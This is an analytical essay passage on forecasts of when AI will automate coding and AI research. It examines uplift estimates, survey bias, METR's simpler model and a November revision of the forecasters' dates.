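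The uplift at AC is the hardest of the three inputs to observe, but the logarithm reduces its effect. An uplift of 10x would give 16 months, and 100x would give 33. The full AI Futures Model implies 32x in its median case, or 25 months. The forecasters chose a lower value because the full model leaves out cases in which AI does a coding task less efficiently than a person would.

One reader of the August update questioned whether any multiplier can identify AC. The reader argued that human programmers might still be essential however much AI speeds them up, in which case a company that laid them off would produce nothing, and that evidence that AI can work without people should count for much more. The objection is sound as a matter of definition, because under Amdahl's law an uplift of 20x means that people still do 5% of the work, and there is no guarantee that AI can do that 5%. The date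 of AC depends on how long the last few per cent take to automate, which the formula can account for only through a higher value for uplift at AC.

### How Kokotajlo arrived at 2x

Kokotajlo combined evidence from three main sources. In METR's second trial, the estimated coding uplift was 1.04x for new developers and about 1.2x for returning ones. He treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought the developers and tasks missing from the trial had made the estimates too low. Anthropic's survey from the spring gave 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

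He didn't publish any weights. The geometric midpoint of 1.04x and 4x is 2.04x, but nothing suggests that he calculated it that way. Greenblatt's 1.7x corresponds to a coding uplift of about 2.9x by the Cobb-Douglas formula if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with code. That uplift would put AC 17 months away instead of 21.

Of the three figures, only METR's came from timing people at work, and those people were maintaining open-source projects in the months before August. Anthropic's survey asked about output in general, but the forecasters used the answers as estimates of coding uplift. The 2x figure is therefore a judgement about an AI company in August, based on one measurement from a different setting and two estimates of somewhat different quantities.

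Anthropic's code output alone couldn't have established its coding uplift, because under Kwa's equations that output is consistent with anything from about 4x to over 100x. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives 23x, which is above Kokotajlo's 20x threshold for AC. Since Anthropic still needed its engineers, either that elasticity is wrong or 20x is too low a threshold for uplift inferred from code output.

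### Does a constant survey bias cancel out?

The forecasters also used Anthropic's surveys to estimate how fast uplift was growing. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was more capable than the long-term trend predicted, so the forecasters assigned its result a later date, when the trend would have reached that level. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

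The September survey's figure is a median for people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the April survey's is a geometric mean for a much broader group. If heavy users gain more than their colleagues, comparing similar groups would show even faster growth. But in another 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic staff reported a gain of 50%, and starting from that 1.5x with the same dates gives a doubling time of 4.9 months.

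Kokotajlo expected Anthropic's staff to overestimate their uplift, but he argued that this would not affect the growth rate much unless the bias had been increasing. That depends on the kind of bias. If staff always report twice the true gain, halving both figures leaves the doubling time at 3.5 months. But today's gain is then half what staff report, so reaching any given level takes one doubling time longer.

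If staff instead overstate the uplift itself by a constant factor, correcting for the bias makes the estimated growth faster. Dividing both survey results by 1.2 gives 1.04x and 3.33x, so the gain grows 56-fold and its doubling time falls from 3.5 months to 2.2. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the September figure by 1.5 puts it below 1x, and the formula then gives no doubling time.

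A growing bias would mean the true doubling time is longer than the answers imply. If staff were accurate in September but reported twice the true gain by April, the doubling time is 4.9 months, very near the 5 months Kokotajlo chose. Some growth in bias is plausible, since people who do most of their work through agents may find it harder to imagine doing it by hand. METR had warned in May that its own earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Kokotajlo's figure is a reasonable allowance for these problems, but the surveys are consistent with any doubling time from about two to five months.

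### Are the doublings equally long?

The formula also assumes that going from a 5% gain to a 10% gain takes as long as going from 500% to 1,000%. Lifland had made a similar assumption for the AI 2027 models, again without data to check it against.

If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, Kokotajlo's 21 months become 18. If each takes 10% more time, they become 25. The effect is larger when more doublings remain. With a current uplift of 1.04x, the 44 months become 30 if the later doublings get faster and 67 if they get slower.

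One clear advantage of uplift over time horizons is that the forecast depends much less on the shape of the curve. Lifland's old requirement, a time horizon of ten working years, was 16 doublings away, and assuming that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before cut the wait from 77 months to 41. Kokotajlo's 20x uplift is only about four doublings away, so the same assumption matters much less.

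### Uplift in the full model

The full AI Futures Model already calculated coding uplift from the share of coding tasks AI can do. This calculation has three free settings: today's uplift, the distribution of difficulty across coding tasks, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. The forecasters used to set that capability level using time horizons. In the new version, they enter the doubling time of the gain instead, and the model calculates the matching level.

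Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, but its doubling time falls as AC approaches, because AI quickly takes over the last human tasks. AI's help also speeds up progress, so uplift is both a cause of progress and a measure of it.

A higher estimate of today's uplift has a third effect, which works against the other two. It implies that more of the recent progress came from AI help. Suppose the gain has been doubling every 5 months while AI makes overall progress 1.2x as fast as people alone could manage. Each doubling then takes 6 months of unaided progress. A forecaster who overlooked this would treat the 5 months as unaided progress, divide by 1.2 for AI help, and expect the next doubling in 4.2 months. Repeated for every remaining doubling, the error would shorten Kokotajlo's 21 months to less than 18, or to 12 if AI made progress 1.7x as fast. The forecasters' August code change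 removed this double counting.

They then combined the model's results from the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and adjusted the dates using their judgement. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, published his own figures for the first time.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | Median | 90% chance of AC by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
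| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is one month earlier than the model's result with his settings. Lifland again added time for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data, but less than in 2025 because the forecasters had tested the new model more thoroughly. Halstead thought the model's results were too certain and lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He worried, among other things, that AI's judgement and its alignment with what people want might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the growth in uplift.

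The new method changed what the forecasts were based on more than it changed the dates. Compared with April, Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five or six.

### Why the methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date for AC. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out what they would imply, and he became somewhat more confident in the result.

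The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown about 10x for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC, which is no easier than guessing the time horizon for AC. All three methods also use the same projections for compute and staff, and the same people chose the inputs to each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple formula's output before he set his values for uplift.

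In February, Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. He and Lifland found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. The scenario reaches AC at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until March 2028.

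This check doesn't rest on the same parameters, but its average understated how far behind schedule software R&D uplift was, and the new method depends on that quantity most. Uplift was well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of what it had been when the scenario began. According to Filan's interview with Lifland, the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by 1.5x in early 2026.

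### METR's simpler model

Kwa had tried a different approach in February, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has 8. He left out time horizons altogether, treated coding and research taste as one kind of work, and assumed that the share of research tasks AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Software S then improves at a rate of

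(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, which is why L is divided by 1 − f. The speedup from AI is both a cause and a gauge here too, since f speeds up research and also marks how far automation has gone.

Kwa based the parameter ranges on other models and on asking around. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software was improving 5x a year and AI could already do 25% to 50% of the research. Kwa also assumed that human labour would double every year until 2029 and then grow 10% a year, and that compute would grow 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Some choices were deliberately conservative, such as never letting AI reach 100% of the work. The median simulation passed 99% automation in 2032.

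That is more than four years after Kokotajlo's date for AC, but uplift grows in a similar way in the two models. Under Amdahl's law uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so the gain, which is uplift minus 1, is f / (1 − f). When f follows Kwa's S-shaped curve, this gain grows as a fixed power of effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the gain doubles at regular intervals, as in Kokotajlo's formula.

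One model can therefore be translated into the other. With software improving 5x a year and compute 2.6x, effective compute grows 13x a year. The translation also requires the increase in effective compute needed to raise f from 50% to 73%, which Kwa put between about 4.5x and 67x. The table starts from an uplift of 1.6x in January 2026, when AI does 37.5% of the work, and keeps effective compute growing 13x a year.

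| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | Doubling time of the gain | 95% automation (20x) | 99% automation (100x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 4.9 months | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 17x | 9.2 months | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 67x | 13.6 months | Late 2031 | 2034 |

Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of Kwa's range. With that doubling time, this calculation reaches 20x in early 2028, a few months before the simple formula's date. The rest of the difference comes mostly from the endpoint, because 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100x. The comparison isn't exact, since Kwa's uplift covers all research work and counts extra workers rather than faster ones.

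The table also fits Kwa's sensitivity analysis, in which he varied one parameter at a time and drew the others at random. The date moved most with the effective compute required for each step of automation and with β, which controls diminishing returns. Raising β to 0.9 moved the median to 2034. Slow automation alone moved it to 2036 only when going from 50% to 73% automation required about a 37-fold increase in efficiency.

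Today's speedup mattered much less. In the middle row of the table, starting from 2x instead of 1.33x brings 99% automation forward by about 15 months, while moving from the bottom row to the top brings it forward by more than five years. Two measurements of uplift taken some time apart would therefore help more than a single good one, because they would show how fast uplift grows as models improve. Kwa suggests repeated uplift studies as one way to estimate that growth rate.

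Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. He also thinks it can't be tested on past data, because AI automated almost no research before 2025. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. Eight educated guesses can't support a conclusion that strong, especially when all the ranges come from people working on closely related models.

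### The November revision

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making overall progress about 1.7x as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

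They switched their attention from AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo's median for SAR was around the end of 2028. Now all the forecasters expected it in 2027, provided that there was no substantial deliberate slowdown in development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the most important of many influences on their forecasts.

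A 1.7x speedup of overall progress requires a much larger uplift for researchers, roughly 5x with Greenblatt's weight for labour. Cotra, who gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, estimates that doubling overall progress takes a 4x to 9x uplift. Months of rapid progress have also used up some of the easier improvements, so she suggests the uplift needed today may be about 10x. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12x.

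Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5x by early November. An uplift of 5x or 10x would mean he had badly underestimated today's uplift, its growth, or both. But METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4x, corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.5x, which is hardly surprising given his inputs. The size of the November revision therefore depends a good deal on which benchmark analysis is right.

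Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new estimate into dates for SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software R&D uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
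| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Labour uplift gives the latest date of these, and is the closest to the method the forecasters had preferred in August. The forecasters think an exponential trend may be too conservative, but also that the self-reports may be too high.

A lower estimate of past uplift can bring a forecast forward, as the two dates in the third row again show. The forecast is December if staff reported their earlier uplift accurately. It is July if AI had given almost no real help a year before, because all the growth in uplift must then have happened within twelve months.

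The straight-line projection of research taste gives an early date only because recent progress has been fast, and it doesn't assume any further acceleration from AI. It would therefore hold even if METR were wrong about how much of the acceleration AI had caused, as long as the pace continued. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The February 2027 date is the least reliable. It comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model, and in the median run, AI already matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026. That is doubtful, because AI models did poorly on METR's tests of judgement in November. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the speedup at that time was growing more slowly than in most of the runs that reached 1.7x.

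The forecasters could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. In August they had put progress at 70% to 90% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, with the speedup from AI lagging behind the rest. In November they calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.
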